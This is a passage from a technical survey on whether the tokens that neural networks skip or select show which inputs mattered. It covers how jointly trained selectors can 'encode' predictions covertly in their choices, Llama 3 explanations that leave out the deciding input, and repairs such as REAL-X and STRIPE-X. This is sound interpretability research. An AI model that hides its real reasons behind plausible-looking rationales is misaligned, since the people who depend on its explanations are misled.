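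### How much a selection can carry

A code needs enough distinct selections to stand for the possible answers. A selector that keeps 4 of 20 tokens can choose from

$$\binom{20}{4} = 4{,}845$$

patterns, which can carry $\log_2 4{,}845 \approx 12.2$ bits of information. A label with two possible values needs one bit. The selection could therefore convey the label and have more than eleven bits to spare, before the predictor uses the content of a single kept word.

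The spare capacity could also convey a degree of confidence. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, note that the predictor can use each pattern as an index to look up a set of probabilities. With 4,845 patterns, it could distinguish probabilities about 0.0002 apart. A well-calibrated output is therefore not evidence that the predictor used the words it received.

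The count is an upper limit, and the predictor can use all of it only if it can distinguish the patterns. BERT adds position information to every token, so its later layers can detect where the gaps are. A recurrent network that receives the kept words one after another, without any marker for the gaps, can't distinguish keeping the first comma from keeping the second. The selector must also process the relevant words before it selects. Transkimmer's first gate scores each word separately, before any attention, so whether it keeps a comma can't depend on whether "not good" comes later.

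### A definition of encoding

A selector can encode its prediction by keeping a comma, but it can also do so with words that look like good reasons. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, discuss reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can infer from "not great" that the review is negative and then keep "terrible", which usually signals a negative review. A person would find this rationale convincing, although "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

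To cover all such cases, Puli and colleagues define encoding by a statistical test. Let $v$ be a set of positions, $x_v$ the words at those positions and $y$ the label. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chooses exactly the positions in $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The selection encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Suppose someone already knows that the words at these positions are $a$. The selection encodes if learning that the selector chose these positions changes the probability of the label.

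In the punctuation example, both reviews have a comma as the third token. If the two reviews are equally common, knowing about the comma leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.5, but learning that the selector kept it raises the probability to 1, so the selection encodes. A selector that always keeps the fifth token, which is "not" or "very", does not encode, because its choice is the same for every review and so carries no information.

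Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs only when the kept words alone don't determine whether the selector would choose them and the choice also adds information about the label. A selector that picks between two words based on something unrelated to the label, such as random noise in the input, meets only the first condition, so it doesn't encode.

Their definition also covers a less obvious case, in which the kept words are relevant but the reason for selecting them is hidden. One of their test sets consists of reviews like "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Some end with "that is it", and others with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. This ending, which Puli and colleagues call a control flow input, determines which adjective describes the film. Suppose the two endings are equally common and each adjective is good or bad at random. If "hollow" is in the film's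 place, the label is negative with probability 0.75, because the word determines the label in half of the reviews and is unrelated to it in the other half. If the selector keeps "hollow" only when no reversal follows, the probability rises to 1, because the selection depends on the ending, which is not in the rationale.

In the definition, $y$ can be either the true label or the model's own output. Puli and colleagues treat the first as explaining the data and the second as explaining the model. For a skip pattern, $y$ should be the model's output, because faithfulness concerns how the model reached its answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

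### From possible codes to trained ones

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training can make encoding the best solution. The objective they study is

$$\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)$$

where $s$ is the selection, $m(x, s)$ is the input with everything else masked, and $R$ is a penalty that grows with the number of selected inputs. They assume that the input determines the label without noise and that there are at least as many inputs as labels. Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one input per example. With only two labels, a single punctuation mark would do for a film review of any length.

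The penalty $R$ has the same purpose as a skip penalty. INVASE, one of the methods studied, penalises the number of selected inputs, just as Skip RNN penalises the number of processed tokens. A penalty meant to make explanations short or networks fast can therefore favour a selection that encodes the output over one that shows which inputs matter. A second proof shows that the best solution also leaves out control flow inputs. Both results describe the optimum of the objective, for selectors flexible enough to reach it, and actual training may stop well short of that.

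Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a selector and predictor that learn together, to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset using a single pixel of each image, and it was right 96.0% of the time. The selector could convey the digit to the predictor through its choice of pixel, since the position of one pixel among 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The pixel's brightness alone can't identify the digit.

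Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to measure how much the selected pixels themselves reveal. They trained it on images with a random half of the pixels masked, so it could not learn to read a code from the mask. The table also includes BASE-X, a jointly trained method they built for comparison, and REAL-X, their proposed repair. A classifier that received whole images reached 97.8%.

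| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The L2X result is convincing because 11.4% accuracy is close to chance. The other gaps are harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observe that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, so its selections could encode little about the digit, yet its accuracy still fell by more than 40 points. The evaluator's own error may explain part of that drop, because a mask that hides nearly the same pixels every time is very different from the random masks it trained on. BASE-X shows clearer signs of encoding, since it marked some digits by selecting few pixels or none.

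*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports an example of Lei and colleagues' design trained on reviews of the appearance of beers. The selector tended to keep colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". The paper suggests that the selector had divided the colours into one group for good reviews and another for bad ones. But colour is also part of a beer's appearance, so these words may be real evidence about the rating. If the choice of colour words did encode the rating, it did so poorly, because the predictor's accuracy was only 76.4%, against 82.3% with the full text.

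Better evidence comes from a variant in which the selector also receives a label predicted from the full text. In another test on beer reviews, with rationales of about eight words, this variant's predictor reached 87.0%, practically the same as a classifier given the whole text (87.1%). A separate predictor trained on the leftover words reached 85.8%. When the words were selected at random, the predictor reached 74.3% and the leftover words gave 83.1%. The variant's rationales therefore removed less of the useful evidence than random words did, yet they led to far better predictions. This is easier to explain if the selector encodes the label in its choice of words than if it simply picks informative ones. For one review that compared a beer to swamp water, the rationale was ". looks", "no" and "no".

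A large language model can encode information in its explanations without any joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to label the reviews containing the two adjectives and list every word it based its selection on. In over 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but not the ending that determined which adjective that was. Those lists were therefore incomplete, but this does not show how the model computed the label, because the list was an additional output and no predictor depended on it.

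These experiments show that selectors can learn to encode when trained on objectives similar to those of skipping networks. None of the experiments used a network that skips tokens to save time, so encoding in such networks is a realistic possibility but not an established fact.

### Repairs and their limits

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third component, a complement predictor, which tries to produce the label from the words outside the rationale. The selector now trains to help the predictor and to make the complement predictor fail. If $L_p$ and $L_c$ are their losses, the added term is

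$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0)$$

which vanishes once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by a margin $h$. A selector that keeps only the comma does badly, because "not good" remains outside for the complement predictor to use.

On the beer reviews, this lowered accuracy on the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6% for the variant that receives a predicted label, but only from 74.6% to 73.2% for Lei and colleagues' original design. Guessing would give about 51%, so the leftover words still contained a good deal of evidence. Two human evaluators who tried to guess the label from the leftover words were right 63.5% of the time with the original design and 58.0% with the repaired variant.

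A complement predictor can't detect every code. Puli and colleagues prove that tests based on the unselected inputs can give a perfect score to a selection that encodes. In the reviews with two adjectives, suppose the selector keeps the one that describes the film. The leftover words are the ending and an adjective about the reviewer's day, and neither reveals the verdict. The predictor succeeds, the complement predictor fails and the rationale is one word long, as the repair requires, but the rationale omits the ending that controlled the choice.

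A different repair trains the predictor separately. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) do this in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, with a method called FRESH that trains a new predictor on the extracted text alone. The selector and the new predictor can't develop a code together, which removes the pressure that joint training creates. But if the extracts already contain a code, the new predictor can learn it from them: when every negative review arrives as a comma, it soon learns what a comma means. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains a model on masked inputs. (Puli and colleagues also use the name FRESH, but for a test on the words left out, so their proof against it doesn't concern this way of training.)

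REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, fixes this by training the predictor on random selections instead. Commas then appear equally often in the selections from positive and negative reviews, so the predictor learns nothing from them. The selector has to find inputs that are informative to this predictor. On artificial data with a control flow input, REAL-X selected that input every time, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. Their ranking is evidence that the selections look plausible, but a selector that used sensible-looking regions as a code could also produce plausible selections.

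REAL-X can still encode when limited to a very small selection. Puli and colleagues let it select only one of four patches in each image. The colour of some patches determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal. For every image, REAL-X selected the animal that gave the label and left out the colour that determined which animal to use. In a simulation where it could select only one input, it did the equivalent for at least 80% of the examples.

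The adjectives show why training the predictor on random selections doesn't prevent this. Such a predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 when it receives nothing, 0.75 when it receives the adjective that describes the film, and 1 when it also receives the ending. The log probabilities are −0.69, −0.29 and 0, so the adjective adds about 0.40 and the ending a further 0.29. With a penalty of 0.35 per selected item, the selector does best by including only the adjective, which it chooses using an ending that the predictor never receives. With a penalty of 0.2 the selector would include both, and with 0.5 it would select nothing. Whether a selector encodes can therefore depend on the size of its penalty.

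Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that measures encoding directly. It takes the average log-probability that EVAL-X gives the label and subtracts a multiple of the information that $E_v$ and $y$ share once the kept words are known. They prove that, with a large enough multiple, every selection that doesn't encode scores above every one that does. For two equally common labels, any score below −0.69 is a sign of encoding, and Llama 3's explanations scored −2.78. The score relies on additional trained models to estimate these probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that estimation errors can make a selection that doesn't encode score too low or one that does score too high. The score also detects encoding only after the selection has been made. They suggest training selectors to raise their scores but leave this to future work.

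### Encoding in skipping networks

Encoding information in the skip pattern matters most when the gate has access to information that the rest of the network lacks. LSTM-Jump computes its jumps from the same hidden state that later goes to the classifier, so the jumps don't need to carry that information. Leap-LSTM's gate also receives a summary of the text that follows, so keeping or skipping a word could in principle give the main network information about later text that it never processes.

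Gates that select tokens by attention can also encode. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model, with weights chosen by hand, that reaches the best possible accuracy on its task. Its highest attention weight always falls on one of two inputs, and a third input determines which. Keeping only the input with the most attention would therefore be encoding, by the same mechanism as with the adjectives. This proves that attention scores can encode, but it does not show how often training produces such weights.

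In a pruned transformer, the states that are kept may also hold information from skipped tokens. By the sixth layer, the hidden state at the comma may already contain "not good", so the network can use that state without needing a code. Guan and colleagues write that under joint training the hidden states also learn to carry features for the gate, so their contents depend partly on what helps the gate choose which tokens to keep.

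A selection can therefore pass the test for encoding and still be a poor explanation. Suppose that, for every text, a transformer drops all the words before its last layer and keeps only the classification token. This selection never varies, so it doesn't encode under Puli and colleagues' definition. They guarantee that all the information in such a selection lies in the values of what it keeps. Here those values are the numbers in a hidden state that has drawn on the entire text, and the skip pattern shows none of them.

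## What models skip, and what stable accuracy shows

Skip patterns can mislead in all these ways, but the published ones look harmless. The trained networks skip articles, prepositions and punctuation, fully process words like "dreadful", and classify texts about as accurately as networks that process every token. Whether this shows that the skipped tokens contained little information depends on what else could have kept the accuracy up.

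### Skips that look sensible

Seo and colleagues print a positive and a negative film review with the fully processed words in a different colour. Skim-RNN skims 92% of the words, including the prepositions, and fully processes words such as "liked", "dreadful" and "tiresome".

The rates over whole datasets vary considerably. The table shows the range across four training settings for Skim-RNN, and single results for Hansen and colleagues' Structural-Jump-LSTM.

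| Network | Dataset | Average words per text | Words fully processed | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim-RNN | SST (film reviews) | 19 | 32–42% | 85.6–86.4% | 86.4% |
| Skim-RNN | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 21 | 36–48% | 81.8–84.2% | 82.5% |
| Skim-RNN | IMDb (film reviews) | 282 | 9–37% | 88.7–91.2% | 91.1% |
| Skim-RNN | AG News (topics) | 43 | 64–89% | 92.5–93.6% | 93.5% |
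| Structural-Jump-LSTM | IMDb | 230 | 19.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Structural-Jump-LSTM | DBPedia (topics) | 47 | 17.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Structural-Jump-LSTM | Yelp (customer reviews) | 136 | 68.8% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Structural-Jump-LSTM | AG News | 8 | 52.0% | 88.3% | 88.0% |

Hansen and colleagues tested four more datasets, and their network beat the ordinary LSTM by 0.3 to 1.0 points on each. The way it saved work differed between datasets. It never jumped on Rotten Tomatoes. On Yelp it jumped but never skipped individual words, so it left out whatever words came before the next punctuation mark or the end of the text.

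By contrast, Transkimmer, the pruned version of BERT by Guan and colleagues, can drop every word of a text and still label it. In one example, a review sentence that ends "the movie lacks both thrills and humor", the network drops definite articles and apostrophes first, then gradually drops the other words, leaving a few key words until last. Only the classification token goes through all twelve layers. In a question-answering example about the Normans, the answer, "France", goes through every layer. The related word "Francia" consists of two tokens, "fran" and "cia", which the network drops at different layers, 4 and 6.

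### Would accuracy fall if important text were skipped?

Hansen and colleagues infer from their accuracies that the skips are meaningful, because "if important text was skipped or jumped over, accuracy would drop significantly". Skipping too much can lower accuracy. In one setting on the Children's Book Test, where the network must fill a gap in a story with one of ten words, Skim-RNN skimmed 98.8% of the text and got 36.4% of the answers right, compared with 49.0% for an ordinary LSTM. Stable accuracy therefore shows that a network hasn't thrown away everything it needed, but it may still have skipped important words.

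The main reason is redundancy. Suppose a film review contains nine opinion words, each of which points to the correct verdict 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the network goes with the majority. It classifies about 99.9% of such reviews correctly if it reads all nine words and about 99.1% if it reads any five. Skipping four words that bear directly on the verdict lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, which is less than the spread between Skim-RNN's four settings on IMDb. Opinion words in real reviews tend to point the same way, so the loss could be even smaller.

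An example from Hansen and colleagues shows this. It comes from DBPedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries in 14 topics. The entry describes a bus called the Enviro200 Dart, and its correct topic is means of transportation. The network skips several nouns and names, which they note people generally consider important. They report that once the network is certain of the topic, it starts jumping to the ends of sentences, though it still reads the first two words of the last one, "The Enviro200". Much of the entry went unread because the topic was already settled. The names of the manufacturer and the market also matter little for choosing among 14 topics, though they would be essential if the question were who builds the bus.

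Two models with the same accuracy can still give different outputs. On the 25,000 test reviews of IMDb, an accuracy of 88.2% means 2,950 errors. If the ordinary LSTM and the skipping network made their errors on entirely different reviews, they would disagree on 5,900 reviews, or 23.6% of the test set, despite having the same accuracy. The real figure is probably much lower, but it can't be calculated from accuracy alone. An explanation of one output depends on whether the skipped words would have changed that output.

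A skipping network can also gain accuracy in ways that hide what it loses by skipping. Seo and colleagues suggest that Skim-RNN sometimes beats an ordinary LSTM because most of its hidden state stays unchanged while it skims, which makes the state more stable over long texts. If so, the network could lose useful evidence from the skimmed words and still be more accurate than the LSTM. Structural-Jump-LSTM's small advantage may come partly from the extra training it gets once its agents are active.

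The argument from accuracy also holds only if the network doesn't process skipped words at all. A network that jumps over four fifths of a review and is right as often as before can evidently do without those words, at least on average and when it still reads the rest. Skim-RNN updates part of its state for every skimmed word, so its accuracy shows only that a smaller update is enough. Transkimmer's accuracy on SST-2 is 92.3%, against 93.0% for BERT, though in the example no word remains at the end. The network could label that sentence only because the classification token had already gathered enough information from the words.

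### Datasets that require little reading

Seo and colleagues chose tasks that don't demand attention to every detail of a text. They say skimming wouldn't suit translation, where most words are crucial. Their choice of tasks partly explains the high skip rates.

The Children's Book Test is an extreme case. The network receives a query, which is a sentence with a missing word, and the twenty sentences that precede it in the book. Hansen and colleagues cite the test's creators, who found that reading only the query gives nearly the same performance as reading everything. Yu and colleagues, like Hansen and colleagues, have their networks read the query first, so a network that jumps over the story has already read almost everything it can use. Hansen and colleagues report that LSTM-Jump did best on the version with missing common nouns when allowed a single jump. They suspect that a network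 tends to jump soon after the query because reading on would degrade the state it has built up.

The accuracies of other models suggest that the stories contain more information about the missing words than the skipping networks used. In the comparison by Seo and colleagues, an ordinary LSTM gets 49.0% of the missing names and 54.9% of the missing common nouns right. The best models of the time, which had attention and other additions, reached 75.0% and 72.0%. Some of that gap may come from better use of the query, but the rest most likely comes from better use of the story. If so, the skipped text was useless to the recurrent networks because they couldn't use the information in it, and a skip pattern doesn't show whether text is useless to any reader or only to the model that skipped it.

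Transkimmer's most drastic pruning raises a similar doubt. On WNLI, a GLUE task that involves judging whether one short text follows from another, Transkimmer drops over 90% of the tokens within three layers. Its accuracy stays at BERT's level of 56.3%, while random guessing would give 50%. Guan and colleagues report the same accuracy for ALBERT without skipping and for DistilBERT and RoBERTa with it. The simplest explanation is that these networks all learned to give the more common label every time. A network that does this can drop every word without losing accuracy.

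Guan and colleagues observe that Transkimmer tends to speed up easier tasks more, and suggest that BERT can solve them in its early layers. But WNLI, on which BERT does little better than chance, has the largest speedup of the nine tasks at 5.56x without padding. SST-2, where BERT reaches 93.0%, has the smallest at 1.58x. Leaving out WNLI lowers the average speedup from about 2.8x to 2.5x. A high skip rate may therefore mean either that the network solved the task early or that it failed to solve it.

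### Different training, different skips

Skim-RNN networks trained on the same data with slightly different settings often skim different shares of the words, which we wouldn't expect if skipped words simply had little information in them. With a small cell of size 10, Seo and colleagues doubled the weight of the skip penalty from 0.01 to 0.02 on AG News. The skim rate fell from 33.7% to 10.6%, though the heavier penalty should have increased skimming, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.5%. In an average article of 43 words, the first network skimmed about 14 words and the second about 5, so at least nine words that the first network skimmed got a full update in the second.

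Their classification and Children's Book Test results contain twelve pairs of networks that differ only in whether the penalty weight is 0.01 or 0.02. The skim rate rises with the penalty in eight pairs and falls in four.

| Dataset | Size of small cell | Skim rate at 0.01 | Skim rate at 0.02 | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 5 | 79.2% | 63.2% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
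| AG News | 10 | 33.7% | 10.6% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 20 | 98.8% | 70.5% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 20 | 99.1% | 54.1% | 38.0% | 54.5% |

On the Children's Book Test, the lower penalty produced two failed networks that skimmed nearly everything. On IMDb and AG News, both networks in each pair worked well. Seo and colleagues don't explain the reversals. One possible explanation is that the networks stopped at different stages of learning to skim, because training ended when accuracy on separate examples hadn't improved for 3,000 steps.

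Whether a model skips a given word in a text also depends on when its gate starts to learn. The question-answering network trained with skimming from scratch had erratic skim rates and gave significantly worse answers. When Seo and colleagues started from a fully trained LSTM, the skim rate rose but performance fell. Both rose when they started from a partly trained one.

Two networks can have similar skim rates but skim different words. Two of the networks for SST skim 61.1% and 62.3% of the words. The words that both skim could make up anything from 23.4% to 61.1% of the text, or about 38% if each network chose at random. Only a word-by-word comparison of skip patterns from repeated training runs could show how much the networks agree. Guan and colleagues used one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, for all the experiments they report, so their results don't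 show how much Transkimmer's patterns would change with a different seed.

### Is skimming better than skipping?

Seo and colleagues claim that skimming words works better than skipping them, which would mean that skimmed words still help. Their results on SQuAD, a task in which the network finds the answer to a question inside a paragraph, don't clearly show that they do. These results are scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the network's answer and the correct one.

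| Treatment of low-rated words | Share of words | Reduction in computation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully processed | – | 1.0x | 75.5 |
| Skipped | 37.7% | 1.4x | 75.7 |
| Skimmed | 39.7% | 1.4x | 75.5 |
| Skipped | 49.7% | 1.6x | 75.6 |
| Skimmed | 56.2% | 1.7x | 75.3 |
| Skimmed | 76.4% | 2.3x | 75.0 |

At similar savings, skipping scores 0.2 and 0.3 points higher than skimming. These differences are too small to prove that skipping is better, but they don't support the claim that skimming is. That claim is based on a graph in which the skimming network scores higher. Seo and colleagues made the graph by moving the gate's threshold after training and plotting F1 against the computation saved.

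The two results are compatible. A stricter threshold makes a network skip or skim words it had learned to process in full, and a skimming network can still get some information from them. This would give skimming an advantage on the graph even if the words the gate had learned to skip or skim were useless.

The same experiments show that the second of the network's two layers skims more than the first. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the second layer is more confident about which words matter. The second layer could equally be skimming more because it receives the results of the first layer's processing and has less left to do.

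### What language models pass over

In language models, skip rates often reflect the design more than the text. A router in Mixture-of-Depths sends 87.5% of tokens around its layer because Raposo and colleagues set that number in advance. When the indexer in DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens from a text of 128,000, it skips the other 98.4%, whether the text is a legal contract or one sentence repeated thousands of times. Such a rate isn't evidence of how much of the text was uninformative.

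The more useful evidence is which tokens get more computation. Raposo and colleagues observe that some tokens go through nearly every routed layer, while others skip these layers whenever possible. In analyses they call preliminary, the tokens that go through more layers tend to be those with less certain next-token predictions.

Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) show the same tendency in more detail in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*. Their method, FlexiDepth, added routers to the upper 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B and left the original weights unchanged. They then asked the model to copy, summarize or continue each of 100 paragraphs from news articles.

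| Task | Average layers used per token | Of the 16 layers it could skip |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 21.95 | about 6 |
| Summarizing | 28.65 | about 12.7 |
| Continuing | 30.27 | about 14.3 |

The model uses few layers when the next token is easy to determine, such as when it only has to repeat the prompt. Luo and colleagues also report that in sums, the tokens to the left of the equals sign take fewer layers than those to the right, where the model has to produce a result. They find this close to human intuition about effort.

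These findings are plausible, but they concern how hard a token is to produce, not how much it contributes. A name may be the most informative word in a paragraph and still be easy to copy. Also, a language model produces each token from the hidden state at the previous token, so when it writes "27 + 15 = 42", it does the work of producing "42" at the equals sign. Luo and colleagues colour each token by the number of layers used to generate it, so the dark colour on "42" records heavy processing of "=". This is unsurprising, but it means that the token that gets the most computation in this example carries almost no information of its own.

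Stable average accuracy can hide large changes on individual benchmarks. Luo and colleagues report that FlexiDepth skips 8 of 32 layers and retains 100.7% of the original performance, averaged over six benchmarks. They trained several models with different penalties and, for each benchmark, chose the one that skipped the target number of layers. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 0.673 to 0.616, or 91.5% of the original, while the score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 0.299 to 0.341, or 114%. Luo and colleagues suggest that skipping may improve results by leaving out noisy parts of the network, and such improvements could also hide losses caused by skipping.

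FlexiDepth's performance doesn't carry over to every setting. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) tested it on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. On the first of five test sets, the original model scored 51.1 and FlexiDepth scored 2.1, so the layers it skipped were evidently needed. MindSkip, an older method that FlexiDepth had easily beaten in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, scored 14.2. The released version of FlexiDepth for Llama 3 8B does well on benchmarks, but *vSkipper* found that its answers differ in length from the original model's when each is free to stop on its own.

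### Image patches that finish early

STEP, the image model in *Where Do Tokens Go?*, assigns a label such as "road" or "car" to every part of a picture. It first merges neighbouring patches that look alike. Partway through the network, small classifiers then predict a label for each remaining token, and a token stops there if the prediction's confidence is above 90% or 95%, depending on the dataset. On high-resolution street scenes, an average of up to 48% of tokens stop before the last layer. More tokens stop early in simple scenes than in complicated ones.

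A token that stops early already has a label, which is part of the output. If a patch of clear road stops at layer 8, the skip pattern shows that the patch was easy for the network to label. The patch is still relevant, since it may make up half of the picture.

*Where Do Tokens Go?* reports a small but consistent loss of quality and suggests that some relevant tokens were discarded or merged too early. On the street scenes, the score for overlap between predicted and correct regions was 75.7 without any reduction, 74.9 with merging alone, and 73.8 with merging and two points at which tokens could stop. Merging therefore accounts for 0.8 points of the loss and early stopping for 1.1. Inferring from a lower score that relevant tokens were lost is safer than inferring from a stable score that the skipped tokens were irrelevant, but a lower score can also have another cause. A token that stops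 with a confident wrong label lowers the score even if nothing relevant to the other tokens was lost.

### Comparisons with chance

If a cruder way of skipping would have done just as well, a skip pattern is not evidence of what was useful to the network. The obvious comparison is a network that skips the same share of tokens at random.

| Study | Evidence on which tokens the model skips | Main comparison |
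|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Example reviews and paragraphs, skim rates | Ordinary LSTM, two other fast recurrent networks |
| Hansen and colleagues | One example entry, reading rates | Ordinary LSTM, five other speed-reading networks |
| Guan and colleagues | Two examples, tokens left at each layer | BERT, other pruning and compression methods |
| Raposo and colleagues | Example sequences, preliminary link to uncertainty | Ordinary transformer, random routing |
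| Luo and colleagues | 100 paragraphs in three tasks, coloured examples | Four other layer-skipping methods |
| *Where Do Tokens Go?* | Example pictures, share of tokens that stop | Unreduced model, other token-reduction methods |

Only Raposo and colleagues include random routing in their main comparison, and their randomly routed models did drastically worse than both the ordinary transformer and the learned router. This is good evidence that the router's choices matter. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from choosing the right tokens, because a random router also treats the same token differently each time, which makes it hard for the rest of the network to adapt. Testing a fixed rule, such as processing every eighth token, would separate the two effects.

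For the recurrent classifiers, stable accuracy is stronger evidence against random skipping when the network skips more. In the imaginary review with nine opinion words, a network that read a random 19.7% of the text, as much as Structural-Jump-LSTM reads on IMDb, would find fewer than two of them on average. It would be right about 86% of the time instead of 99.9%. So a network that reads this little and keeps its accuracy is unlikely to be choosing at random. On Yelp, where the network reads 68.8%, a random choice might do nearly as well. Even on IMDb, the network could be following a rule about position, such as reading the opening of a review because it usually reveals the verdict. A fairer test would compare the network with an LSTM that reads only the first fifth of each review.

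Random skipping can also do surprisingly well. In the beer review experiments in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, about eight randomly chosen words were enough for 74.3% accuracy.

It is also unclear how much a model gains from making a separate skip decision for each token. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) found it difficult to use a pre-trained language model's hidden states to decide token by token which layers to skip. Making one decision for a whole sequence looked more promising. If that holds more widely, some of the token-to-token differences in a skip pattern may contribute little to the model's performance.

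None of the main comparisons in the table includes a rule based on word frequency. Articles and prepositions are among the most common words in English, so a rule that skips the most common words and reads the rest would also skip "the" and "of" and read "dreadful" and "tiresome". This comparison would be especially informative for a one-layer Skim-RNN, whose gate amounts to a fixed ranking of words with a moving threshold. If skipping a list of common words gave the same accuracy at the same skip rate, the sensible-looking skip pattern would not be evidence that the gate had learned anything about film reviews.

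## How skip patterns compare with human reading and human annotations

People also skip words when they read. Their eyes rest on one word for about a quarter of a second, which is called a fixation, then move on, and they never land on some words. Hahn and Keller (2016) report in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention* that readers of newspaper articles skip about 40% of the words with no apparent loss of understanding. If a network skipped the same words as people, it would be easier to accept its skip pattern as a record of what mattered in the text. Researchers have tested for such agreement using recordings of eye movements and rationales, which are the words that people mark as reasons for a label.

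### NEAT, a model of human skipping

Hahn and Keller hypothesize that human reading balances understanding the text precisely against looking at as few words as possible. They built a network called NEAT to test this. An LSTM, the reader, goes through the text in stretches of 50 words and predicts each next word. For each word, a gate determines whether the reader receives the word itself or only a marker with no information about it. At the end of the stretch, a second LSTM, the decoder, tries to reconstruct all 50 words from the reader's last hidden state.

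The gate receives the word itself, the reader's hidden state and the probability that the reader had given to the word. Hahn and Keller let the gate preview the word because people can often identify the next word at the edge of their vision and then skip it.

The training objective adds a cost for each word read:

$$-\sum_i \log P_{\text{reader}}(w_i) - \sum_i \log P_{\text{decoder}}(w_i) + \alpha \sum_i \omega_i$$

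Here $\omega_i$ is 1 if the reader receives word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is 5. Reading a word therefore improves the objective only if it lowers the two losses by more than 5 in total. With natural logarithms, the product of the two probabilities has to grow more than about 148-fold.

Hahn and Keller first trained the reader and the decoder on about 200 million words from the *Daily Mail*, with words skipped at random. They then froze both and trained only the gate, using REINFORCE. Because the reader and decoder learned from random skips, like the predictor in REAL-X, they could not develop a code with the gate in which the choice of skipped words carries information. NEAT therefore probably reads a word for its content, which can't be assumed of most skipping networks. Hahn and Keller used no eye-tracking data in training.

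### NEAT and ten newspaper readers

The test used the Dundee corpus, which records the eye movements of ten native English speakers as they each read 20 texts from *The Independent*. Hahn and Keller set three texts aside to measure how often people fixate a word. They rescaled NEAT's probabilities to match that rate and predicted a fixation wherever the result was above 0.5. The last column of the table combines the share of predicted skips that were real with the share of real skips that the method found.

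| Prediction based on | Fixations and skips predicted correctly | F1 for skips |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice at the human rate | 52.6% | 37.9 |
| NEAT | 63.7% | 53.0 |
| Surprisal (how unexpected a word is, given all earlier words) | 64.1% | 53.6 |
| Word frequency | 67.9% | 58.3 |
| Word length | 68.4% | 49.0 |
| Another reader | 69.5% | 53.6 |

NEAT's accuracy is about two thirds of the way from that of random choice to that of another human reader, and word length gets more than nine tenths of the way. The table leaves out a simpler rule, which is to predict that every word is fixated. People fixated 61.3% of the words in the test texts, so this rule would be right about 61.3% of the time, though it would never predict a skip. NEAT's accuracy is only 2.4 points higher.

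This is still a respectable result for Hahn and Keller's hypothesis. They grant that frequency and length explain most of human skipping, but NEAT was not explicitly trained to use frequency. It learned to skip common words because of the task and the penalty for each word read. The result is less encouraging for using human agreement to test a skip pattern, because word length alone predicts human skipping with higher overall accuracy than the network does.

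NEAT also resembles people in which kinds of words it reads. The table gives the share of words fixated, or read, in some categories.

| Part of speech | People | NEAT | Frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 80.3% | 69.8% | 98.7% |
| Adjectives | 78.9% | 72.8% | 98.4% |
| Verbs | 66.7% | 64.7% | 74.4% |
| Pronouns | 49.2% | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| Prepositions | 46.1% | 53.8% | 21.6% |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 45.2% | 44.8% | 22.9% |
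| Conjunctions | 36.7% | 50.7% | 14.6% |

Across all eleven categories, NEAT's rates correlate with the human rates at 0.92, and the frequency rule's rates at 0.94. NEAT's rates are much closer in size to the human ones, with a mean squared error of 57 against 450 for the frequency rule. Part of that advantage comes from NEAT giving a probability for each word, while the frequency rule gives only a yes or no.

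People fixate on conjunctions less than on any other type of word. A reader whose eyes never land on the conjunction "but" in the film review can still take the review as praise, because a glimpse is enough to identify such a short word. A human skip is therefore closer to skimming than to jumping, and it is poor evidence that the reader didn't use the word.

The third resemblance is that both people and NEAT are less likely to fixate a word if they have just fixated the one before it. For people, the probability is then 0.85 times the overall rate, compared with 0.81 times for NEAT and 0.91 times for the frequency rule. People fixate about 52% of words after a fixation and 76% after a skip, while NEAT reads about 49% and 78%.

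These similar numbers probably have different causes. Human eyes typically move seven to nine characters at a time, so a jump that skips one word tends to land on the next. NEAT has no eye movements, and its gate receives only the word, the hidden state and the reader's prediction. If it reads more after a skip, the reason must lie in those inputs.

### Human skips inside the model

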